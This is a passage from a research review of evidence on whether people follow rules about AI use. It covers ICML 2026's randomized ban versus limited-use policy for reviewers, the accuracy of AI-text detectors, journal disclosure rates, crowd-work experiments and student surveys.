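People may not need to vote on the rule itself. In *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation* (Schories, 2022), groups elected a representative who decided whether to change the game. Those who had originally opposed the change responded most, the opposite of the pattern at Brown. A randomly appointed leader brought no such benefit. A university might therefore benefit from letting elected student representatives approve its AI rules, as Stanford did with proctoring, although a laboratory game can't show how much.

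### Workplace computer rules

Long before chatbots, employers told staff not to share passwords or copy customer data to private devices. These rules are the closest precedent for workplace AI policies, and the two often overlap. For example, pasting a customer's file into a chatbot may break both.

Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, in *Seeing the forest and the trees*, combined 25 quantitative studies of why employees follow such rules and sorted 105 possible influences into 17 categories. They later expanded the analysis to 95 papers and 401 variables. Employees' attitudes toward the policy and their personal sense of right and wrong were among the factors most closely related to compliance, while expected punishment was less closely related. Other pooled results suggest that sanctions matter more for malicious violations than for careless ones.

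This resembles Tyler's finding in Chicago that morality mattered more than fear of punishment, and it has the same weaknesses. Many of these studies ask employees what they intend to do instead of recording what they do. Employees usually report their attitudes and intentions on the same questionnaire, so those who want to look conscientious will give good answers to both. The two will then appear closely related even if neither predicts how employees behave at work.

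Surveys can also understate the importance of detection. If everyone in an office thinks the chance of getting caught is between 3% and 7%, such small differences can't explain much about who breaks the rules. Software that raised the chance to 50% might still change behavior a great deal.

### Rules on online platforms

Online platforms can observe violations directly, so they are a better place to test whether people follow a rule they have seen. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, J. Nathan Matias (2019) ran such a test in a Reddit community with 13 million subscribers. He randomly chose which discussions would display the community's rules at the top.

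Newcomers were more than eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules in discussions that displayed them. They also took part about 70% more, perhaps because the rules reassured people who had been afraid of harassment. This is some of the best evidence that telling people a rule reduces violations. However, the notice also said that moderators would remove comments that broke the rules, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of clarity. The notice may also have changed who joined the discussions as well as how they behaved.

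The number of violations can rise even when the rate falls. Suppose that without the notice, newcomers posted 100 comments and 60 followed the rules, leaving 40 violations. If the notice increased the number of comments to 170 and the share that followed the rules to 68%, there would be about 54 violations. A clear AI policy could have the same effect if it encouraged cautious people to start using AI and some of them then broke the rules.

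In *Social media governance*, Tyler, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues (2021) found that Facebook users who had broken the platform's rules were less likely to break them again if they felt that Facebook had treated them fairly. This improves on Tyler's telephone interviews, because the researchers could see what users did later. But they did not randomly assign users to feel fairly treated, so other differences between users could explain the result. For example, someone who broke a rule by accident may accept the penalty as fair and would probably not have done it again anyway.

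### Public input on how AI models behave

AI companies have also asked the public to help write rules, but mainly rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and was about as good at language and mathematics.

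In 2025, OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge its models' answers. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave, and changed some parts of the document.

Neither project measured whether users became less likely to misuse the models, and there is little reason to expect that they did. Participants helped decide what a chatbot should say about contested subjects. They had no vote on how people may use it, such as whether students may hand in its essays. Most users have probably never heard of either project. Even if a company let its users vote on its acceptable-use policy, each would be one voter among hundreds of millions, while the experiments that found a benefit mostly used small groups.

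### Do norms and sanctions work together?

A penalty can weaken people's sense of obligation, as the day-care fine in Haifa may have done. The voting experiments suggest that penalties and a sense of obligation can also support each other. At Brown, people who had voted for a penalty cooperated most when their own group had introduced it.

In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015) had forty groups harvest from a shared resource that they could easily use up. Some groups voted on conservation rules, and others had rules imposed on them. Some groups of each kind could fine members who broke the rules. Cooperation was highest in groups with both a vote and fines, and it continued after the researchers took the fines away. It was lowest in groups with fines but no vote.

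That result fits Ostrom's observation that lasting communities let members help make the rules and also punish violations. It may also explain why research on punishment is so inconsistent, since people can see a fine as mutual protection if they voted for it and as bullying if they didn't. But the experiment had only about ten groups in each condition, so it needs to be repeated on a larger scale before anyone relies on it.

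Norms and sanctions can also be more useful together simply because their effects add up. In the inequality b > c + m + p·s, the student who gains 10 from a chatbot essay faces an effort of 1, a moral burden of 4 and an expected penalty of 3, for a total of 8. A class vote that raises the moral burden to 5 would bring the total to 9, and spot checks that raise the expected penalty to 4.2 would bring it to 9.2. Either measure alone leaves the total below 10, so the student still cheats. Together they bring it to 10.2, and the student stops.

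Either measure would then appear to have failed if evaluated alone. Conversely, if most students already feel strongly enough to obey, spot checks will appear useless because there is hardly any cheating left to prevent.

### How to test a vote on an AI rule

ICML asked each reviewer which of two AI policies they preferred, but the reviewers did not vote as a group on a rule that would bind everyone. The method from Brown could be adapted to test such a vote in university seminars. At the start of term, every student would vote either to ban AI from essays or to allow it with disclosure. The researchers would then randomly choose which seminars' votes to count and impose the ban on the rest. Teachers in all seminars with a ban would explain it in the same words, check for violations equally often and apply the same penalties. If voting on a rule increases compliance, students who voted for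 the ban should break it less often where their seminar's vote adopted it than where the researchers imposed it.

Students would have to know in advance that their votes might not count, and some might resent it when theirs didn't. A third set of seminars should therefore receive the ban without a vote, which the 2019 weighting method makes possible. The researchers should also tell some of the overruled seminars that most of their members had wanted the ban. Otherwise, a difference could arise because students in the voting seminars had learned that their classmates supported the ban.

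To detect chatbot use, researchers could again use a short supervised test after the essay. They would need about 42 seminars under the ban in each condition to detect a fall in violations from 10% to 5%, assuming 20 students per seminar and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates. If only half of the seminars voted for the ban, researchers would have to count the votes in about 84 to find 42 that had chosen it. Comparing only students who voted the same way would require even more seminars.

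## A randomized test: two rules for AI use in peer review

The closest available test of a clear AI rule took place at ICML, the machine-learning conference that asked its reviewers which of two AI policies they preferred. The 2026 meeting had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers, many of whom had to review because they had submitted papers. For some of these reviewers, ICML decided at random whether they had to work without AI. Kim and colleagues, including several of the conference's organizers, published the results in September 2026.

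### The two rules

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before writing new rules for 2026, the organizers surveyed past reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The first survey offered two policies that both allowed some AI use, and several of the 150 people who replied asked why a complete ban wasn't an option. In a second survey, which included a ban and drew 74 replies, about 40% strongly preferred the ban for their own reviewing, while about 30% strongly preferred to use LLMs. The organizers wrote two policies because they decided that any single rule would alienate much of the field.

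The ban prohibits LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The limited-use rule lets reviewers ask an LLM to explain the paper, find related work and polish a review they have already written. They may not ask it to judge the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, draft the review or suggest questions for the authors. ICML published examples for the limited-use rule and a sample workflow, in which the reviewer writes an assessment without the LLM and then uses it again only for polishing. Some distinctions are still narrow. For example, a reviewer may ask clarifying questions about a paper but may not ask for a summary of it.

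These rules were hard to overlook. Reviewers saw their assigned rule on their reviewing page and a reminder on every paper. For every review, they also had to affirm on the form that they had followed the rule, and the form included a warning that a violation could lead ICML to reject their own papers.

The organizers also tried to make the rules feel fair. Authors could demand the ban for their own paper, but those who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it themselves. Survey respondents overwhelmingly thought this requirement was fair, and the organizers hoped it would improve compliance. The requirement also makes the stated preferences a little harder to interpret, since a reviewer who liked using LLMs had to accept the ban if a coauthor demanded it.

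### Random assignment

Authors demanded the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited use and 49.9% were happy with either.

Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to limited use. They included only reviewers who had agreed to work under either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed limited use. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar workloads and attitudes to AI, so a clear difference in their AI use would have to come from the rules.

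The experiment is limited because it included only people without a strong preference. ICML did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred limited use, and those are the people a ban most needs to restrain. A conference that banned AI for everyone would probably see more violations than ICML did.

### What the ban changed

Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, the commercial detector, which labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It labeled 48.2% of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under limited use. By a rough calculation, the true gap is between 7 and 19 percentage points, so the assigned rule changed what reviewers did.

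The second figure, 64.6% of reviews under limited use, may include reviews that followed the rule. Reviewers were allowed to have a chatbot fix the English in criticisms they had thought of themselves, and Pangram may label such a review as mixed or even AI-generated. Under the ban, the same label is much stronger evidence of a violation, because almost any AI help was forbidden.

The ban had little effect on papers' acceptance or scores. In a separate randomization, the organizers took papers whose authors had allowed limited use, moved 1,686 of them to the ban, and left 15,191 under limited use. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under limited use, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under limited use were about 7% longer, and the area chairs, who oversee reviewers, rated them very slightly better.

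A reviewer who obeys the ban may therefore spend a good deal more time without visibly changing the outcome. In a later survey, 76% of the reviewers who had used LLMs said it saved time. But some authors don't want anyone to put their unpublished work into a chatbot, and for them the ban is worthwhile even if the scores stay the same.

### Reviewers who chose the ban

Pangram labeled 59.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for the ban, compared with 47.4% among those who had accepted either rule and ended up under the ban. This difference could mean that people follow a rule better when they have chosen it, but does not establish it.

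But reviewers who ask for a ban on AI probably dislike using it, and would have written more of their reviews by hand under any rule. A similar pattern appears under limited use, where 29.0% of reviews were human-written among reviewers who had asked for that rule, compared with 37.0% among those who had accepted either. Reviewers who asked for limited use did so because they wanted to use AI, and choosing the rule is unlikely to have made them use more. A selection effect could therefore explain both gaps.

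The experiment at Brown University dealt with this problem by comparing people who had voted the same way. ICML could have similarly compared reviewers who asked for the ban, by telling some that it applied to them because they had asked and others that a lottery had assigned them to it. Instead, it granted every such request.

ICML also didn't tell reviewers which authors had objected to AI, so those objections could not have swayed them. Papers whose authors had demanded the ban received no more human-written reviews than papers switched to it at random (50.6% and 58.8%, a difference that could be due to chance). Reviewers might feel more obliged to write a review without AI if they knew a paper's authors had asked for one, and a future conference could easily test this.

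### How far to trust the detector

All of these percentages depend on Pangram, so its errors matter. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. They began with 3,499 that people had written for conferences up to 2017, before chatbots could have helped. They then had LLMs polish some of these, expand the main points of others and write new reviews from scratch. On the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied instructions, the two commercial detectors labeled these shares as "AI":

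| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| By a person alone | 0% | 1.0% |
| By a person, then polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By an LLM expanding a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By an LLM given the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

A conference that allows polishing has to distinguish polished reviews (second row) from AI-generated ones (last row), and a 3% error rate is too high for that. ICML received roughly 34,000 reviews under limited use. If LLMs had polished half of them and done nothing else, Pangram would have labeled about 530 permissible reviews as AI-generated. Detectors also flag reviews that an LLM expanded from a person's notes (third row) at almost the same rate as AI-generated ones, although the person supplied the opinions. It is unclear whether ICML's limited-use rule allows this kind of expansion.

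Pangram labeled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human," so it would miss most reviewers who broke a ban only by polishing. At ICML, 73.8% of the reviewers who used LLMs reported using them for polishing, more than for any other purpose. If the ban mainly stopped people from polishing, it reduced AI use by more than the 12.8-point gap suggests.

Going by the same figure, if every reviewer in the limited-use group had used AI to polish every review and done nothing more, Pangram should have labeled about 75% of the reviews human-written. It labeled only 35% that way, so many reviewers probably went well beyond polishing. However, Saha and colleagues tested an early 2026 version of Pangram, and a later one may be more sensitive to editing.

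Another possibility is that polishing changes reviews more in practice than in a study. Saha and colleagues told the LLMs to preserve the content and did not show them the paper under review. When the researchers dropped these precautions, the LLMs often added material. One reviewer had praised a paper's results and asked a few questions, but the polished version opened with a recommendation to reject and added demands for more experiments. A reviewer who submitted that text without reading it closely would have let an LLM judge the paper while trying to obey the rule.

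Even under the ban, the 51.8% of reviews that Pangram did not label human-written only approximates the violation rate. Pangram made no mistakes on the wholly human reviews in Saha and colleagues' test, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that its false-positive rate is much higher when "mixed" verdicts count as AI use, as they do here. Grammar checkers, which the ban exempts, can also lead to mixed verdicts. When Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from Grammarly, a writing assistant, on 100 human reviews, Pangram labeled 11 of them mixed.

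Detectors do very well on text that is entirely human or entirely AI-written. In a small test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by three recent models. But detectors can do worse when a new model comes out. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on rewrites by each company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by its next one. The detectors usually caught more than 85% of the rewrites, but only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

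Adding more detectors can mean wrongly flagging more human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 side by side, one for each model version, and caught nearly every rewrite, but also falsely flagged about one in eight human abstracts. Pangram, tested separately, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Updates do help. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that Pangram was worse at recognizing text by GPT-5.4 than by other models until an update in May 2026. But a conference can't wait for an update, because it has to act while the reviews are coming in.

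The newest LLMs may be better suited to enforcing limited-use rules, because they can judge who had the ideas separately from who wrote the prose. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this on 860 documents of many kinds, including peer reviews. When a person had the ideas and an LLM wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99.3% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol 96.6%.

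That is much closer to what the limited-use rule requires, and it makes Saha and colleagues' pessimism seem a little dated. But an error rate of 0.7% would still mean about 120 false accusations among 17,000 polished reviews. Some models also do poorly on the reverse case, in which a person puts an LLM's ideas into their own words. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized AI ideas in only 64% of such texts, although Fable 5.2 did so in 98%. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses and then writes them up by hand breaks the rule in this way.

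### What reviewers admitted

In July 2026, after the review process ended, Kim and colleagues invited reviewers to take an anonymous survey. Of the 732 respondents who reviewed under the ban, 165 (22.5%) said they had used an LLM anyway. Of the 425 who reviewed under limited use, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use that their rule explicitly prohibited. The most common prohibited use was brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), followed by drafting part of the review (16.2%) and identifying the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%).

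These figures don't prove that people obey a ban better than a limited-use rule. The survey covered all reviewers, including those who had chosen their rule, so people who liked using AI were more likely to be under limited use. Still, limited use could plausibly be harder to obey, because a reviewer who already has the paper open in a chatbot can break the rule by typing one more question. Many reviewers also used AI in ways the rule did not mention. About 41% had an LLM check whether the paper was technically correct, which could count as understanding the paper or as judging it.

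The true rates are probably higher. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and 41% of those who did had received ICML's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for the awards hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for rule-breakers who ignored the survey or lied. Some reviewers may also have hesitated to admit, even anonymously, to something ICML had recently punished their colleagues for.

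Kim and colleagues also excluded the 506 reviewers, out of roughly 11,000 under the ban, whom ICML had caught breaking it. Including them would raise the violation rate from 22.5% to about 26%. Nearly 10% of reviewers in the survey said they weren't sure which rule they had been under. They may have forgotten after several months or preferred not to say.

Some reviewers blamed their workload and others blamed unclear limits, but unclear limits are a much weaker excuse under the ban, which left little to interpret. Better examples might therefore help reviewers under the limited-use rule, but would do little for someone who knowingly broke the ban because of their workload. This is hard to check because Kim and colleagues did not report the reasons separately for each rule.

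The best evidence that the rules themselves kept people from using AI comes from those who did not use it. Of the 609 who explained why, 61.7% cited the policy. Smaller shares wanted to protect their independent judgment (22.2%) or distrusted LLMs (21.5%), and many gave more than one reason. The policy figure may be somewhat inflated, because following the rules is a respectable reason to give in a survey. It also doesn't show whether people felt obliged to follow the rule, as Tyler would expect, or were afraid of losing their own papers.

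### Who got caught

To decide whom to punish, ICML relied on hidden marks planted in the papers rather than on general AI-text detectors. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the marks exposed LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. A person checked every case, and the organizers put the chance of even one false accusation in the whole process at about one in 10,000.

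The penalties were severe. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the traps had flagged more than half of their reviews. Most papers have several authors, so many people had a paper rejected because of what a coauthor had done. Other authors lost a reviewer partway through the process.

The hidden marks flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while the 22.5% in the survey is a share of people. The gap is narrower when both figures count people, since the 506 reviewers were about 4.6% of those under the ban. If everyone else broke the ban at the rate the survey suggests, ICML caught about one violator in six.

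Even that is probably too generous, because the survey likely missed many violators. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have caught only the most careless, and people had known about it for almost the entire review period. The penalty was therefore harsh but unlikely, and research on deterrence suggests that likelihood matters more than severity.

The same test flagged about 2.9% of reviews under limited use, where ICML punished nobody. That is roughly twice the rate under the ban, which suggests the ban also reduced the crudest kind of AI use. But reviewers who wanted to use LLMs were concentrated under limited use, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the rule.

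Many survey respondents doubted that a conference could enforce any AI rule. A few said this doubt changed which policy they preferred. Some of these now favored a total ban because they expected reviewers to stretch any permission. Others wanted to allow almost everything and judge only the quality of the review, since unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors." Where a conference can't enforce its restrictions, Kim and colleagues lean toward clearer guidance, lighter workloads and open disclosure.

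### No group without a rule

Every reviewer had a rule, so the experiment can't show how much they would have used AI without one. Part of the 12.8-point gap may come from the ban holding reviewers back, and part from the limited-use rule encouraging reviewers who would otherwise have hesitated. No group received a vaguer rule, so the experiment can't show whether ICML's examples and reminders prevented any violations.

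The ban also carried a threat of punishment, so reviewers who obeyed it may have thought it fair or may have worried about being caught by hidden marks and having a paper rejected. ICML could separate these motives only by placing some willing reviewers under a ban it had credibly promised not to enforce. Even then, the results would cover only machine-learning researchers, who know more than most people about what an LLM can do and how to hide its use.

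ICML gave its area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs, so they came closest to having no rule. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 46.9% had used an LLM, compared with 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of those under limited use. This is consistent with the idea that a ban lowers AI use and explicit permission raises it. But area chairs do a different job, mostly summarizing other people's reviews, and some didn't feel free to use AI even without a rule against it. Among those who avoided LLMs and explained why, 30.5% gave policy-related reasons, such as not knowing whether they were allowed to use one.

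## Rules on AI in journals, classrooms, crowd work and workplaces

ICML reminded reviewers of its AI rules on every paper and rejected papers by people it caught breaking them. Most AI rules are publicized and enforced much less. A journal may mention AI only in its instructions for authors, a teacher may add a paragraph to a syllabus, and often nobody checks whether people comply. Such rules are a better test of what a rule can achieve when people have little to fear from breaking it.

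### Journals

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compared leading journals with and without AI policies, using 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529.

The researchers estimated the share of AI writing from the words in large groups of abstracts instead of judging each paper. Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by AI. If it appears in 3% of the abstracts in a group, AI probably wrote about 20% of them, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The actual method, maximum likelihood estimation, finds the share of AI text that best fits the words as a whole.

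The estimated share rose sharply from 2023 on, at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. Three other ways of detecting AI text gave the same result.

Most of the rules didn't require authors to use less AI, so this doesn't mean that authors ignored them. Nearly 97% of the journals that allow AI with disclosure accept it for writing and editing. Two influential bodies, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, set the pattern in 2023. In their guidelines, they ruled out AI as an author and told researchers to declare their use of it. He and Bu think that preventing AI use is neither practical nor necessary. AI also helps people who write in a second language, and AI text grew faster in papers from countries where English isn't the main language.

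An author who uses a chatbot to correct the English and discloses it has followed a disclosure rule. Journals with bans would be a better test of whether authors follow the rules, but there were only 27, too few to analyze separately.

He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare the same journal before and after the change. They may have counted a 2023 paper as published under a policy that appeared in late 2024. Authors also often finish writing before they decide where to submit, so one journal's rule has little chance to affect how they write.

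Disclosure rates are better evidence of whether authors follow the rules. Of the 75,172 papers from 2023 onward whose full text He and Bu could search, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers still showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

The true disclosure rate is probably higher, because the count covers statements in the methods and acknowledgments, while many journals want a separate statement just before the references and a few want it in the cover letter. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 medical-education articles in which about 2.5% disclosed AI use. Some authors who disclosed nothing also broke no rule, because policies commonly exempt AI that only corrects language. Still, these corrections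 are unlikely to close the gap between disclosure and use, since 81% of the researchers in a 2024 survey had used AI somewhere in their work.

Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, and about 70% of all the journals had such a policy. Assuming that journals with and without policies publish similar numbers of papers, this is roughly the share one would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure.

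### Why authors don't disclose

An author can be worse off obeying a disclosure rule than breaking it. Disclosing AI use may lower the author's standing, while hiding it carries little risk because editors can rarely prove it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research in which people thought employees who got help from AI were less competent and less motivated than those who got help from a person. Reviewers are also suspicious of AI-assisted manuscripts.

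Guilt normally discourages people from breaking rules, but guilt about using AI can also encourage rule-breaking. Ahmetoglu and colleagues report that students who felt guiltier about using AI were less willing to use it for creative tasks, but also less willing to admit using it. In the inequality b > c + m + p·s, b rises along with m because someone who is ashamed of using AI gains more by hiding it.

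Other authors may not remember what they should disclose. In one experiment, people wrote texts and came up with ideas, sometimes with AI. A week later they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially if they had mixed their work with the AI's.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed a form, DAISY, that asks authors about each kind of AI use and turns their answers into a statement. They tried it with 31 academics. Statements made with the form were more complete and 127 characters longer on average, and the academics were no less comfortable with them. But the researchers asked every participant for a statement, so the study can't show whether a form would persuade authors to disclose AI use they would otherwise not mention. If a journal made the form compulsory, authors who wanted to hide their AI use would have to lie about it.

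### Crowd workers

Researchers who pay people online for their own opinions or writing often want them to use no AI. The best experiment on how to prevent AI use in this work is from July 2023 and is now dated. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Prolific to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words, which is slow for a person but easy for a chatbot (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Workers who received no instructions about AI used it for about a third of the summaries, according to a detector that the researchers had trained for this task.

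The researchers then randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. Some workers received no request about AI, some received only a hint to use their own words, and some received a direct request not to use LLMs. Within each of these groups, some workers also faced an obstacle. The detector gave these estimates of LLM use:

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
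| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint ("in your own words") | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request and an obstacle together reduced LLM use by more than 40%, from 27.6% to about 16%. The direct request alone reduced it only to 24.0%, a difference that chance could explain. On average, the direct request lowered LLM use by about six percentage points across all three columns, and each obstacle lowered it by seven or eight across the rows. The direct request therefore worked almost as well as an obstacle, but neither came close to halving LLM use on its own. The hint had very little effect, which suggests that a request has to name the forbidden tool.

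The obstacles would work less well now, because chatbots can read images. The direct request also had a drawback, since workers who received it used fewer of the abstract's essential terms in the summaries that the detector classified as human-written. Veselovsky and colleagues don't explain why.

A follow-up reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested a stronger request. Researchers told 50 Prolific workers that a survey needed "real opinions of real people" and asked them to agree to complete it without AI. Suspected AI use was zero in this group and 8% in the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reliably detecting even a halving of AI use, from 8% to 4%, would have required about 550 people in each group.

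The starting rate was much lower than in 2023, probably because people can answer an opinion survey quickly. The benefit of cheating on a task (b in the inequality) may matter more than the wording of the rule.

### What students know and what they say they would do

*Student Perceptions of AI-Assisted Writing and Academic Integrity* (2025), a survey of 401 students at American universities in April 2024, reports that students' awareness of their university's AI policy had no significant effect on their ethical views or behavior. Their belief that AI writing is cheating was a much better predictor. If clear rules reduce misuse, students who know the policy should misuse AI less.

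The finding about behavior is weak. The questionnaire asked students to rate how serious various activities were as misconduct, and the researchers interpret their measure of "AI-assisted writing" sometimes as use of AI and sometimes as a rating of its seriousness. The survey may therefore not have measured behavior. Knowing the policy may also lead students to use AI less where it is forbidden and more where it is allowed, and these effects could cancel out if the sample included both groups.

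Other researchers have asked students how they would respond to a specific rule. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont in the winter of 2024–25 and analyzed 634 responses. They asked how likely students would be to use AI under four policies:

| Policy | Share likely or extremely likely to use AI |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | 52.5% |
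| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| Use allowed with citation | 40.9% |
| Ban | 13.3% |

The ban lowered intended use by 39.2 percentage points compared with unrestricted use. But every student rated all four policies in the same question, which made the contrast obvious, and many may have given the answer that seemed proper. The difference between the first two rows suggests that some students hold back when a teacher says nothing about AI.

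Intended use was about the same under the citation rule as with no policy. This may be partly because students don't know how to follow the rule. Only 31.4% said they knew how to cite AI properly, and 19% said the AI rules in their courses were unclear. A teacher could fix both problems with little effort, but clearer rules might increase AI use as well as reduce misuse.

Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, avoided the contrast problem. They showed each of 595 students at a Norwegian business school only one policy, chosen at random, and asked whether they would use AI in the course:

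| | AI allowed | AI banned | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% | 20.7 points |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% | 37.2 points |

The ban greatly reduced students' intentions to use AI, but more than half still intended to use it. Women responded much more strongly than men, and women with the best admission grades said they would stop using AI altogether.

In a class like this one, nearly equal shares of men and women would use AI if it were allowed. Under a ban, 67 of every 100 men would still use it, compared with 46 of every 100 women. The ban would reduce misuse by less than its supporters hoped. If AI raises grades and nobody enforces the ban, more men than women would also get higher grades by breaking the rule, which would put women at a disadvantage they didn't have before.

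### When someone is watching

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) imposed a ban on AI in an experiment at Middlebury. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The students worked in computer labs, which the researchers randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Staff read the rule aloud, asked students to put their phones away and watched them work.

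In the experiment, about 70% of students used AI where it was allowed, and almost none did where it was forbidden. The students in the survey had expected to break a ban more often, but they were probably imagining an ordinary assignment done in private. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of supervision by staff, because every group with a ban was also supervised.

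Students who obeyed the ban also learned less. On a test without AI immediately afterward, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The benefit lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. A rule that lets students use AI for explanations but not for drafting might therefore protect learning better than a complete ban, though it would be harder to supervise.

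### Teaching students how to follow a rule

Many universities now tell students to use AI for learning, not for solutions, and leave them to work out what that means. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of explaining this guidance in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. They randomly assigned all 1,024 students in the course and analyzed the 431 who completed every stage.

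The shortest version was a two-sentence reminder to treat AI as a tutor. The second showed comics with model requests to a chatbot, the third had students assemble such requests from a menu, and the fourth had them write their own and get automatic feedback. Before and after, students wrote requests that would help a classmate learn instead of simply getting the answer, and the researchers scored them out of 100:

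| Instruction | Typical time | Immediate gain | Gain six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points |
| Comics | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points |
| Choosing from a menu | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points |
| Writing with feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points |

Three minutes of examples helped far more than stating the rule alone, although much of the gain faded. The small gain from the reminder may be partly due to practice, because every group received some instruction.

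The trial shows that students can learn what a good request looks like, but not whether they write such requests when homework is due. Xiao and colleagues did not count violations. Final exam scores were about the same in all four groups. Students who had seen only the reminder reported using AI as a tutor at least as often as the others, so by students' own account, knowing more about how to follow the policy didn't lead them to follow it more often.

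Students can also make a rule clearer by rewriting it. In *AI in the Classroom*, Chaback and Gray (2026) gave first-year engineering students their current course's AI policy, which prohibited AI unless an assignment required it, and asked teams to revise it for the next course. Of the 23 teams, 12 prohibited AI unless an instructor permitted it, 11 allowed it for some activities, most often debugging, and none chose unrestricted use. The teams may have written strict policies because they started from one.

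Fifteen teams removed the reference to the honor code or the consequences of breaking the rule, though the assignment had asked them to cover penalties in a separate section. Nineteen added something about disclosure, so the students were relying heavily on a kind of rule that few journal authors obey. Chaback and Gray did not study whether anyone followed the new policies.

### A take-home exam at Brown

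In spring 2026, an economics professor at Brown University gave a take-home midterm for the first time. It was a closed-book exam on the honor system, and students could take it at any time within an eleven-hour window. The 86 students averaged 96 out of 100, while earlier midterms, which the professor considered easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. After the professor announced that the final would be supervised, eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final.

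*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analyzed the published scores of the 59 students who remained. Their average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. The professor concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm. Others argued that the final was harder, or that students did worse because they were anxious and had less time.

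Those alternatives could explain a lower average, but the strongest students on the midterm should still have tended to do best on the final. Topaz and Bahl calculated that the correlation between the two scores should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06. They also ran permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the final scores among the students to see how strong a relationship chance alone would produce. The real relationship was no stronger than chance, and the tests would have detected a correlation of the expected strength more than 90% of the time.

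The midterm scores were therefore almost no help in predicting a student's score on the final. A chatbot may have written the midterm answers, or the final may have tested very different knowledge. The scores don't show which explanation is right, how many students cheated or who they were. However, many students proved one result with the same needlessly complicated argument that ChatGPT produced when the professor gave it the question, which points to AI use.

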